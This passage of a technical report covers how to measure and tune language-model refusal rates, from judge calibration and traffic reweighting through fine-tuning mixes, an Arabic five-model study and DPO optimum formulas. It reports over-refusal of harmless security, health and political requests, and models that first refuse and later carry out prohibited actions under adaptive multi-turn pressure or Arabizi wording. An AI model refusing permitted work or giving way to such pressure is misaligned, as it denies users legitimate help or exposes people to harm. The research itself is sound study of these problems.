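where r is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity, measured on m₁ refusals and m₀ answers. If 100 labelled refusals and 500 labelled answers support the figures above, and n is 10,000, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.6% (2.4% with the adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples). The developer still can't tell whether B is below 1%.

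More than 90% of that variance comes from the specificity, so most of the human labelling should go to answers. Lee and colleagues' allocation rule gives about 14 labelled answers per labelled refusal in this case. When refusals are rare, it may be better to have people check every response the judge flags, plus a random sample of the others. In the example, they would find 102 real refusals among the 300 flagged responses. If they found none in a sample of 500 unflagged responses, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 58 more, so the rate for these 10,000 responses would be between 1.0% and 1.6%.

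*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. The formula also doesn't help when the judge flags nothing and its sensitivity is unknown. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer-transaction agents, concludes that without human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. If the sensitivity is known, the rule-of-three bound can be divided by it. For a judge that catches one refusal in five, the true rate could be as high as 0.5% even with no flags in 3,000 requests.

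Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when refusals are more common in the human-labelled set than in the test, as long as the judge's rate of each kind of mistake is the same in both. That condition can easily fail when the model changes. If a new version declines more gently, a judge whose sensitivity was measured on blunt refusals may miss some of its refusals. Developers should recheck the judge for each model, and separately on harmless and harmful requests.

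### Slices that an average hides

A study by Campbell and colleagues, published by Scale AI's research group Scale Labs, shows how much refusal rates can vary within one kind of work. The researchers analysed 2,390 requests, all from defenders in a student competition where teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 requests (12.2%). They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and no requests to analyse logs.

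The wording of a request mattered too. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of requests in which users indicated they were authorised, such as by saying they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those without such statements. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove these statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could come from retrying alone, so the test needs a control that resends the original requests unchanged.

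The models date from 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. The headline figure of 12.2% also depends on the definition of refusal. The paper includes soft refusals and vague answers in it, whereas the accompanying post, Campbell's *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), describes it as the rate of outright refusals. Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds because the phrase patterns overcounted refusals. The correction formula can't fix this, because the published agreement figures imply a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.73, which would turn 12.2% into a negative rate. The judge's error rates on the 200 checked responses evidently don't apply to the full set.

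Each slice needs its own count and interval. A rate of 43.8% could come from 7 refusals in 16 requests, with a Wilson interval of 23% to 67%, or from 70 in 160, with an interval of 36% to 51%.

### Reweighting a test set to real traffic

Once the developer has a rate for each slice, they can estimate the rate in real traffic by weighting each slice by its share of that traffic. In this invented example, all the requests are harmless:

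| Slice | Test requests | Refused | Share of traffic | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 500 | 0 (0%) | 95% | 0 |
| Health | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 4% | 0.08 points |
| Security | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1% | 0.12 points |

The model refuses 5.6% of the test set, but its estimated refusal rate on traffic, B, is 0.20%. This estimate is uncertain because, by the rule of three, the true rate on everyday requests could be as high as 0.6%, which would add 0.57 points to B and nearly quadruple it. Everyday requests make up most of the traffic but the smallest part of the test set, so more of them should be tested next.

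Reweighting also fails when the test requests in a slice differ from the real ones. If the security slice contains deliberately difficult requests, changing its weight won't make them typical of what security staff ask. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that the design of a test substantially affects the over-refusal it measures. Reweighting also can't recover a slice that is missing from the test, such as a language nobody included. A few hundred real requests from each large slice are a better basis than a large public test set. For H, the shares of different harms in traffic are uncertain, because the developer knows only about the misuse it has detected.

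### Sessions and long tasks

A response depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so requests that share a session aren't independent tests. Gupta (2026), in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, sent 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts to four models under two system prompts and collected 3,200 responses. The study counted a response as over-compliant if the model answered when it should have asked for clarification, declined or deferred. In the first analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused a run of ambiguous prompts, a "refusal cascade" that none of the other three models showed.

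Gupta then repeated the test with a new session for every prompt and three seeded runs. The cascade was an artifact of sending the prompts one after another in the same conversation, but over-compliance remained common in all the models. A developer can check whether responses are influencing each other by shuffling the requests and seeing if the rate changes.

In long tasks, developers also want to measure how the earlier conversation affects refusals. *BLINDSPOT* tests 13 models as agents with tools, in conversations that average 14.7 turns, where a simulated user adapts to each refusal. The preliminary results show that a model may refuse at first and comply later. GPT-5.6 Sol later carried out the prohibited action in 5% of the tasks where it had first refused, and Mistral Large 3 did so in 60%. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of the adversarial tasks, but maintained its refusal to the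 end in only 42%.

Models that refused more often at first also tended to keep refusing for longer, so a first-turn test gives some indication of how models rank, but it is a poor guide to how often a model completes prohibited actions. GPT-4o completed a prohibited action in 5% of adversarial tasks when the test stopped after one turn and in 22% when it ran to the end. Asif and colleagues also found that judging only the final response missed 18% of over-refusals and 22% of unsafe completions. For agents, the developer should measure H over whole tasks and record whether the prohibited action took place.

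### Monitoring after release

The pre-release rate describes one version of the service and one mix of requests, and both will change. The most useful breakdowns to track are by topic, language and script, business customer, and position in the conversation. Script is included because Zbib and colleagues found that H fell when users wrote Arabic in Latin letters. Refusals by a content filter need a separate count. Counting distinct requests also helps, since one user who sends the same refused question five times can otherwise add five refusals to the count.

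Small changes take a lot of data to detect. A developer needs about 4,700 independent requests before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in B from 0.5% to 1%. For a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, the developer needs about 86,000 before and 86,000 after. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes this calculation and adjusts for testing many slices at once. Without an adjustment, a developer who tests 40 slices at the usual 5% level should expect two false alarms per round of testing.

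A change in the rate may come from the traffic, the model or the judge. In the example above, B would rise from 0.20% to 0.44% if security requests tripled from 1% to 3% of traffic. It would also rise to 0.44% if the traffic stayed the same and the model refused 36% of security requests, up from 12%. Only the second case requires work on the model.

Three checks can separate the causes. The developer can send a fixed set of requests to the live service every week. If the refusal rate on this set changes by more than chance allows, something in the service has changed, even if nobody announced an update. Running the current judge on stored old responses will reveal a change in the judge, because those responses can't have changed. The developer can also send a sample of this month's requests to the previous version of the model, if it is still available. If that version refuses them as often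 as the current one does, the traffic has changed.

The fixed set gradually becomes less representative, especially for harmful requests, because people who want harmful answers look for new wording. Developers can add new requests each quarter while tracking results on the old ones separately. They should also keep the set out of training, or the model may learn to handle those requests without improving on similar ones.

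Any change to the model, system prompt, filter or refusal policy is a reason to repeat the full measurement, and new human labels are also needed if the model or judge is new. Between changes, it is sensible to recalibrate when the interval for the measured rate is entirely on the wrong side of the target for two periods in a row, either overall or in a slice with its own target. If a change in traffic caused this, the developer should first check whether the target still makes sense, because a service that has gained many security customers may need a separate limit for them.

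## Setting the rate through the training examples

When a model's measured refusal rate misses its target, the simplest remedy is to change the share of refusals in the supervised fine-tuning examples and train again. The new refusal rate rarely matches that share exactly, though in theory it should, so developers try several mixes and measure the rate each one produces.

### The rate that minimises the loss

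Supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each example response. Suppose that a share p of the example responses to one kind of request are refusals, and that the model refuses such requests with probability q. The part of the average loss that depends on q is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The rest of the loss depends only on how the model words its refusals and answers. The derivative with respect to the model's refusal rate q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q equals p, the share of refusals in the training examples. If 20% of the examples are refusals, the model fits them best by refusing 20% of the time. The refusal-rate term of the loss is then 0.500, compared with 0.545 at q = 0.1 and 0.693 at q = 0.5.

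The examples often come from a random source, such as a larger model that refuses 20% of these requests, so the share of refusals varies from one dataset to the next. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A developer can avoid this variation by picking exactly 200 refusals and 800 answers.

The result also assumes that the model samples at a temperature of 1. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) checked 256 examples from a safety dataset and found that most of the refusals open with a refusal phrase and then give an explanation. If the first token determines whether the response is a refusal, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so a refusal rate of 20% falls to about 6%, and at a temperature of 0 it falls to zero.

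The refusal rate also depends on how the software averages the loss. Some training code averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses, which gives each token of a short response more weight. If refusals are 20 tokens long and answers are 200, the first token of a refusal counts ten times as much as the first token of an answer, and the best q rises from 20% to 71%. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch at once largely avoids this problem.

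Developers rarely want a model to refuse 20% of one kind of request. They usually pair every harmful request with a refusal and every harmless one with an answer. A model that separated the two classes perfectly would minimise its loss with B = 0% and H = 100%, whatever the share of refusals in the training examples. The share matters for requests that the model can't tell apart. If 300 harmful questions about locks and 100 harmless ones look the same to the model, it minimises its loss by refusing 75% of both.

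The overall share of refusals in a training set doesn't predict the refusal rate on any particular class of prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

### Why the rate misses its target

Refusals spread to requests that aren't in the training examples. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate from 9.5% to 84.8% on those requests, and from 2% to 74% on the safe prompts in XSTest, most of which have nothing to do with politics. On three general tests of harmful requests, unsafe responses fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, so a developer who tested only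 harmful requests would have judged the training a success.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute the spread of refusals to the harmless parts of harmful requests. They rewrote harmful requests to remove only the harm. For example, a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about how to get documents from a filing cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. After that training, it also refused 96% of much looser rewrites, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office. Adding ordinary harmless examples with four times the weight of the refusals lowered these rates only to 71% and 45%, respectively.

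Correct labels don't fully prevent this. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied the gradients in Llama 2, meaning the changes to the model's parameters that each example calls for. One training step on harmful examples changes the log of the ratio between the probabilities of a refusal and a helpful answer, on a harmless request that resembles them, by approximately

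η⟨g₁ − g₂, h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, h is the average gradient from the harmful examples, and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or answer the harmless request. The angle brackets measure how far two gradients point the same way. Chen and colleagues found that h resembled g₁ more than g₂, so learning to refuse the harmful request tends to make refusal of the harmless one more likely. Gradients from harmful examples also resembled each other, so their effects add up, while those from the harmless look-alikes were more scattered.

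Training also normally stops before the loss reaches its minimum. A model that starts at q0 = 2% and trains towards 20% may stop at 10%. López-Ávila and colleagues trained for up to 12 passes over the data. Later checkpoints often had less over-refusal but more unsafe responses, so the stopping point, like the mix, affected the balance between the two.

Finally, the mix of training examples differs from real traffic, so its refusal rate needs the same reweighting as a test set's. The way developers produce the examples can also distort the mix. López-Ávila and colleagues had the model write its own refusals and checked them with a classifier. With one attempt per prompt, 19.9% of the harmful prompts had no acceptable refusal. Dropping those prompts would probably remove many that the model was least inclined to refuse, which are the ones it most needs training on. Retrying with stronger instructions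 reduced that share to 0.2%.

### What contrast examples add

Contrast examples add answers to harmless requests that the model confuses with harmful ones. In the example with the locks, adding 200 answered harmless questions would lower the best-fitting refusal rate, q, from 75% to 50%. If that drop applied equally to the harmful questions, the model would answer more of them too, which would be a poor tradeoff. Ideally, the model also learns what distinguishes the two groups, so that q can fall for harmless questions and stay high for harmful ones.

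CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset from Brahman and colleagues, applied this idea to more than safety. It covers five categories of requests to decline: unsafe, incomplete, unsupported (the model lacks the ability), indeterminate (there is no settled answer) and humanizing (the request treats the model as a person). As Jain and colleagues describe it, the dataset has about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples for training. Its test set has 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer. Jain and colleagues thought the share of contrast examples was low, so they built a balanced set for questions about dates and recent events, with about 2,000 refusals and 2,000 contrast examples.

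*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe, included 10,983 prompts from CoCoNot among its 939,344 fine-tuning prompts. It reports that contrast prompts like CoCoNot's helped prevent over-refusal, but gives no figure for the effect. Removing all the safety data lowered the model's average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills about the same.

Xue and colleagues measured the effect of contrast examples directly. They compared about 22,000 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca with 248 harmless requests rewritten from the harmful training examples. The same refusals went into both mixes, and the model was again the uncensored Llama 3:

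| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (everyday requests), refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics), refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench hard set (harmless), refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Sorry-Bench (harmful), not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked much better despite being about 90 times fewer, but they also made the model refuse a smaller share of harmful requests. The paper claims that over-refusal fell below the level of the untrained model, but its table contradicts this. The counts come from a list of refusal phrases, so they have the weaknesses of any phrase-matching judge. Looser rewrites helped less. With the loosest, the refusal rate on Koala was 60%, slightly worse than with Alpaca.

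López-Ávila and colleagues paired harmless and harmful prompts on the same political subject. For example, the harmless prompt might ask what role a border agency played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one might ask for an argument condemning the agency. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from such pairs to the training set cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, measured on 1,539 pairs not used in training. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The harmless examples used a different loss, which penalised KL divergence from the original model, so this isn't a pure test of log loss.

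The benefit was also limited to the subjects the pairs covered. In a later comparison on two models, training on the harmless prompts from the pairs cut refusals on the harmless side by about 50 percentage points in each model, but over-refusal on XSTest hardly changed (it stayed at 13.2% in one model and went from 18.0% to 19.2% in the other). A developer therefore needs contrast examples for each subject where users get refused. The source of the answers also matters. In a separate comparison, using the model's own checked answers to general prompts instead of another model's reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. Repeating three of the recipes with a second random seed changed the XSTest rate by up to eight points, so small improvements on XSTest could be due to chance.

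### Five models in Arabic

Zbib and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the refusal share. They did 130 training runs on five models: two built for Arabic (Fanar 9B and ALLaM 7B) and three multilingual ones (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5). The training data paired harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary Arabic instructions with helpful answers. The researchers translated the harmful prompts from an English dataset into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. They measured B and H on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts from AraSafe, a test set written by people.

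The judge, a guard classifier called Qwen3Guard, matched the final human labels on 88.7% of 300 audited responses. On one part of the audit, it undercounted refusals of harmless requests (B = 16.7%, compared with 23.3% under the human labels) and overcounted refusals of harmful ones (H = 82.0%, compared with 76.7%). If the same errors apply to the full test, the published B rates are too low and the H rates too high. The audit also included 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, and 25 of them gave harmful help.

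Training on refusals alone pushed every model towards refusing everything. After ten steps of 32 examples each, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused at least 96% of harmless prompts, and the Qwen models refused more than 80% by step 30. The log-loss result predicts this, because when p = 1 the loss keeps falling until q reaches 1 on every request the model treats as similar.

The Qwen models passed through useful operating points during training. After ten steps, the 7B model had B = 18.4% and H = 92.0%, almost the same as the best mix found for it later. Five steps later, B had risen to 38.6%. For this model, the main benefit of adding helpful examples seems to have been stability, since the developer no longer has to stop training at exactly the right moment.

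The researchers then varied the mix. In this table, 95/5 means 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals, and each cell gives B/H in percent:

| Model | Before | 95/5 | 80/20 | 70/30 | Selected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4/86.2 | 17.7/92.4 | 25.8/94.7 | 28.1/94.7 | 16.5/92.3 |
| Fanar | 28.8/74.7 | 8.6/79.0 | 13.3/86.8 | not tested | 14.0/90.0 |
| Llama | 10.6/79.6 | 26.1/93.5 | 34.9/96.2 | 35.9/95.5 | 22.0/92.8 |
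| Qwen 3B | 9.5/71.1 | 22.6/92.0 | 32.4/95.8 | 35.3/96.3 | 22.6/92.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3/69.9 | 18.8/92.0 | 27.8/95.8 | 30.6/96.0 | 18.6/92.4 |

More refusals in the mix generally raised both B and H, but the effect of the same mix varied widely between models. With 5% refusals, B more than doubled in Llama and the Qwen models but fell by about 20 points in Fanar. The last column shows the selected run for each model, which has the lowest B among runs with H of at least 90%. Every selected run except Fanar's used the 95/5 mix.

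Raising the share of refusals in the training examples had less effect than a simple calculation suggests. Going from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds of a refusal in the examples by about eight, which adds 2.1 to the log-odds, but in ALLaM the log-odds of B rose by only 0.6. One reason could be that the model was already nearly certain about most requests, so a shift in their log-odds hardly changed the average.

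The comparison is also flawed because the amount of training differed between mixes. On the 70/30 mix, ALLaM's B fell from 39.9% at an early checkpoint to 19.5% at a later one, a larger change than the difference between any two of its mixes. Four other ALLaM runs at 80/20 had B between 12.2% and 23.2% and H below 90%, well short of the 94.7% in the table. Those runs were meant to test the order of the examples, but the software reshuffled the examples, so order probably doesn't explain the gap.

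The selected runs were more stable. When the researchers repeated them with two more seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points for B and 1.1 for H. Four models stayed above H = 90% in all three runs, and Fanar did in two.

Zbib and colleagues then tried adding either DPO or a separate guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, to the selected models. They also tested the selected models on Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters:

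| Model | Selected run | After DPO | With guard | Selected run on Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 16.5/92.3 | 16.3/88.1 | 16.9/89.2 | 43.3/74.8 |
| Fanar | 14.0/90.0 | not measured | 22.0/93.7 | 2.5/53.3 |
| Llama | 22.0/92.8 | 31.3/96.2 | 18.5/89.9 | 57.1/88.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6/92.8 | 17.9/86.1 | 14.8/82.4 | 19.6/34.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 18.6/92.4 | 13.7/89.5 | 11.6/86.9 | 11.2/43.3 |

The DPO step used 10,000 harmful pairs that favoured a refusal and 10,000 harmless pairs that favoured an answer. It made Qwen 7B refuse both harmful and harmless prompts less often, but made Llama refuse both more often, so testing only one model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The log-loss result doesn't carry over to DPO, where the share of pairs that favour refusal doesn't determine q.

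The guard's effects are harder to interpret. Before any fine-tuning, it moved Fanar from 28.8/74.7 to 5.4/82.2, and afterwards it lowered H in four of the five models. A filter that only blocks responses can't reduce refusals, so either this one did more than block or the judge didn't classify its blocks as refusals. Llama Guard 3 also doesn't officially support Arabic. The results are weak evidence about filters in general.

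Raising the requirement from H = 90% to H = 95% increased B by 8 to 9 points for Llama and the Qwen models. For ALLaM the published increase is 23 points, but this depends on which runs were available. One ALLaM run had B = 24.3% and H = 94.8%, so a developer willing to accept an H 0.2 points below the target would have seen B rise by about 8 points there too. No Fanar run in the comparison reached 95%. For Qwen 7B, the stricter target raised B by 8.7 points and H by 2.7 points. In traffic with 0.2% harmful requests, that is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is at least 1,600 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

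On Arabizi, the selected mixes raised H in every model, but none reached 90% and three stayed below 55%. A likely cause is that all the training refusals were in Modern Standard Arabic, though the researchers didn't test this by training on Arabizi. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model wrote the Arabizi prompts and the judge was only 77.5% accurate on responses to them. Qwen 3B's drop is still too large to ignore. Before fine-tuning, it refused 86.2% of the harmful prompts in this set in standard Arabic and 22.9% in Arabizi.

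### Searching for the mix

A developer can find a suitable mix of answers and refusals by trial and interpolation. The developer keeps the number of examples, the number of passes and the learning rate the same in every run, replacing answers with refusals instead of adding refusals. They then train on two mixes, one expected to give a refusal rate below the target and one expected to give a rate above it. If the target doesn't lie between the two measured rates, one of the mixes has to be more extreme.

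Interpolation works best when both the share of refusals in the training examples and the resulting refusal rate are expressed in log-odds. Suppose the target for Qwen 7B is H = 94%. The 95/5 and 80/20 runs gave H = 91.95% and H = 95.77%, and a straight line between them in log-odds reaches 94% when about 10% of the training examples are refusals. At exactly 10%, the same method predicts H = 94.1% and B = 22.8%.

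Zbib and colleagues trained Qwen 7B four times on a 90/10 mix, so we can check the prediction. B averaged 25.5% and H averaged 94.2%. The prediction was almost exact for H but nearly three points too low for B. Individual runs varied, with H between 92.5% and 95.3% and B between 21.7% and 28.7%, so a developer who trained only once could have missed the target by more than a point.

The final mix therefore needs at least three runs with different seeds. If H must not fall below 94%, the developer should aim higher than that, because if runs centre on 94%, half of them will fall below it. Choosing the best of several runs also favours lucky results, so the chosen model still needs the final check on unused requests.

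Changing the share of refusals in the mix moves B and H in the same direction, so it can't meet separate targets for them. Reducing the share from 20% to 5% lowered Qwen 7B's B by 9 points and its H by 4. The contrast pairs in the political study also lowered H by about 4 points, but they lowered B by 29. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest adding contrast examples first and adjusting the share afterwards.

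Each new target rate needs another search, which takes five training runs, two to bracket the target and three at the final mix. A new base model also needs its own search, since the best mix for ALLaM was a poor one for Fanar. The number of runs grows quickly when categories of refusal have separate targets. Trying every combination of three shares for each of CoCoNot's five categories would take 243 runs. Jain and colleagues call retraining on different mixes the default way to set refusal rates, and point out that it may require a new model for every user who wants a different rate.

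## Why pairwise preference losses do not fix a refusal rate

In supervised fine-tuning, the best-fitting refusal probability equals the share of refusals among the examples. With preference pairs, it depends on the share of labels favouring refusal, the starting model, and β, the weight on staying close to that model. At a commonly used value of β, raising the share of labels favouring refusal from 52% to 60% can turn a model that usually answers a request into one that usually refuses it.

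### The DPO loss and its optimum

DPO trains on a request x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂. For each such pair, Rafailov and colleagues define the loss as

−ln σ(β ln[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives response y to request x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The quantity inside σ is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The loss falls as this quantity grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the loss therefore measures improvement over the reference model's odds.

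The DPO loss is derived from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. The model that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Solving for r gives an expression in the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the request. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response over another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The term for the request cancels in the difference, leaving the DPO loss.

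Now take one request with only two possible responses, refuse and comply. Let p be the share of labels that prefer refusal, and write logit(q) for the log-odds of q. For a label that favours refusal, the quantity inside σ is m = β[logit(q) − logit(q0)]. For a label that favours compliance, it is −m. The average loss is

−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m).

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is zero when σ(m) = p. Solving for q gives

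logit(q) = logit(q0) + logit(p)/β.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for any pair of responses and shows that it also holds for RLHF.

The formula assumes enough labels for p to match people's true preferences, a model flexible enough to set q separately for each request, and training that reaches the minimum. In practice, training can stop far short of that minimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often tuned models gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability, after adjusting for length. Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO, did so for 53% of test-set pairs. The achievable figure under the formula was 97%, taking the median over a range of β values.

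### How sensitive the result is to the labels

Suppose that the reference model refuses a request 10% of the time. The formula gives these refusal probabilities after full training:

| Labels preferring refusal | q at β = 0.1 | q at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 20% | 10.7% |
| 55% | 45% | 12.0% |
| 60% | 87% | 14.3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

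At β = 0.1, a common setting, the formula multiplies the log-odds of the labels by ten. Refusal probabilities from 5% to 95% therefore correspond to label shares from only 48% to 63%. With 1,000 labels and p = 52%, the standard error of the share is about 1.6 percentage points. Moving p by one standard error in either direction gives a q between 12% and 32%, and the 95% interval for q runs from 7% to 46%. Under log loss, 1,000 examples of which 20% are refusals give a one-standard-error range of 18.7% to 21.3%. DPO would need about 64,000 labels for this one request to match that precision.

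A larger β reduces the sensitivity but also keeps the model closer to where it started. At β = 1, 69% of labels must favour refusal for the model to refuse 20% of the time.

Annotators rarely split as evenly as 52 to 48. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which trained annotators disagreed on 37% and 23% of comparisons. If every comparison within a study had the same split, the majority would be about 76% of annotators in the first study and 87% in the second. At β = 0.1, either majority would raise q from 10% to over 99.9%.

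A developer who writes the labels can remove the sampling noise by labelling exactly 520 of 1,000 pairs in favour of refusal. That would produce the intended 20% refusal rate only for requests that the model refused 10% of the time before tuning.

### What the loss leaves open

The same preference labels change the refusal rate by different amounts depending on where it starts. If 52% of labels favour refusal (p = 52%) and β = 0.1, a request refused 1% of the time before training is refused 2.2% of the time afterwards, while one refused 50% of the time rises to 69%. Bringing both to 20% would require 58% of labels to favour refusal for the first request and 47% for the second. The developer would therefore have to measure each request's initial refusal rate, q0, before choosing the labels.

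A model's initial refusal rate can also outweigh the majority of labels. At β = 1, a model that initially refuses 10% of the time still answers 86% of the time at minimum loss, even when 60% of labels favour refusal. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens whenever the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are below −1/β times the reward gap, and concludes that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. That conclusion seems too strong, because *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two have the same optimum under the Bradley–Terry model, whatever the reference model prefers. But Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model does what most labels favour.

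Repeating the training makes the problem worse. Some developers run several rounds of preference training, each using the latest model as the new reference, so every round adds logit(p)/β to the log-odds of refusal. With p = 52% and β = 0.1, the refusal probability would rise from 10% to 20%, 36%, 55%, 73% and 86% over five rounds, even if the annotators' opinions never changed. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated rounds of a related method, IPO, can concentrate nearly all the probability on a few responses or make it swing back and forth between them, depending on the settings. They report similar behaviour for DPO.

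Real models also have more than two possible responses. One model might refuse a request 20% of the time and help 80% of the time, while another refuses 2% of the time, helps 8% of the time and gives a confused reply the other 90%. The odds of refusing rather than helping are 1 to 4 in both, so the two models have the same DPO loss on a pair made of the refusal and the helpful answer. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, which *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls likelihood underdetermination. Researchers have often found that both probabilities fall during DPO.

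When both responses in a pair lose probability during training, that probability can go to responses that no annotator has seen. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that DPO's optimum can give a high probability to tokens that never appear in a preferred response. The refusal rate falls if the lost probability goes to a confused reply, but it may rise if the probability goes to a refusal worded differently from the one in the pair, even though the label favoured the helpful answer.

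Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a shortcut in how DPO calculates its loss. They rewrite the loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, as two parts. One raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often people prefer it, and the other keeps the model near the reference model. The second part needs no labels, so it could cover every response, but standard DPO calculates it only for the labelled pairs. Their method, PRO, groups all the unlabelled responses into one and includes that group in the calculation. If an optimum exists, this determines the total probability of the labelled responses. The result still depends on the reference model, the labels and the weight on each part, and PRO has no setting for a target refusal rate.

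The DPO loss also has no term for the overall refusal rate. It is an average over pairs, and each pair concerns one request. For example, if 1,000 harmless requests all start at a refusal probability of q0 = 1%, with 45% of labels favouring refusal and β = 0.1, the benign refusal rate B is 0.14% at the optimum. If 100 of those requests look suspicious enough that 55% of their labels favour refusal, B rises to 0.82%. The loss is at its minimum in both cases, and setting a target of 0.5% would not change either result. Training on one request affects others because they share parameters, but those effects depend on how similarly the model represents the requests. Controlling the overall rate requires an added constraint on the average refusal probability across requests.

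### When all the labels agree

If every label for a request favours refusal, p = 1 and logit(p) is infinite, so the DPO optimum is q = 1 for any β and any q0 above zero. Labels are usually unanimous in practice, because Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the vast majority of preference datasets have one annotator per pair or publish only the majority's choice. A single label gives an observed share of 0% or 100%, even if annotators in general are split. Azar and colleagues make the same point about small samples. When 80% of people prefer a response, three labels will all favour it about half the time.

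*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) tracks the margin, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, as DPO approaches this optimum. The gradient increases the margin at every finite value, but by less as the margin grows. In theory, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of training time and never settles. After 2,000 steps on mathematics problems, the margin of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 1,540. In six other models from five families, it ended between 204 and 629. If the preferred response were a refusal and the rejected one an answer, a margin of 204 would make the answer practically impossible.

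DPO has a stopping point when some of the labels disagree. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, Xu and colleagues' theory predicts that the margin will stop at (1/β) ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is the shift logit(p)/β in the formula for q, with p = 1 − ε. At β = 0.1, the predicted margins are 29, 22 and 14 for flip rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, but the measured margins were 114, 97 and 64. Xu and colleagues account for the difference by dividing β by a factor fitted to the training data. This factor ranged from about 1.9 to 4.4 depending on the amount of data, and they can't yet predict it. If it also applied to refusal training, a label share of 52% would give a refusal probability between 34% and 79%, rather than the 20% in the table.

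IPO, short for Identity Preference Optimization, gives the margin a finite target even when all labels agree. Azar and colleagues designed it for this purpose. For each pair, its loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is the change in the margin from the reference model and τ plays the role of β. If training pushes h past 1/(2τ), the loss starts to rise again. In Xu and colleagues' tests with τ = 0.1, IPO's margin stayed near the predicted value of 5 in all the model families.

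For one request with two responses, averaging this loss over the labels gives an optimum of

logit(q) = logit(q0) + (2p − 1)/(2τ).

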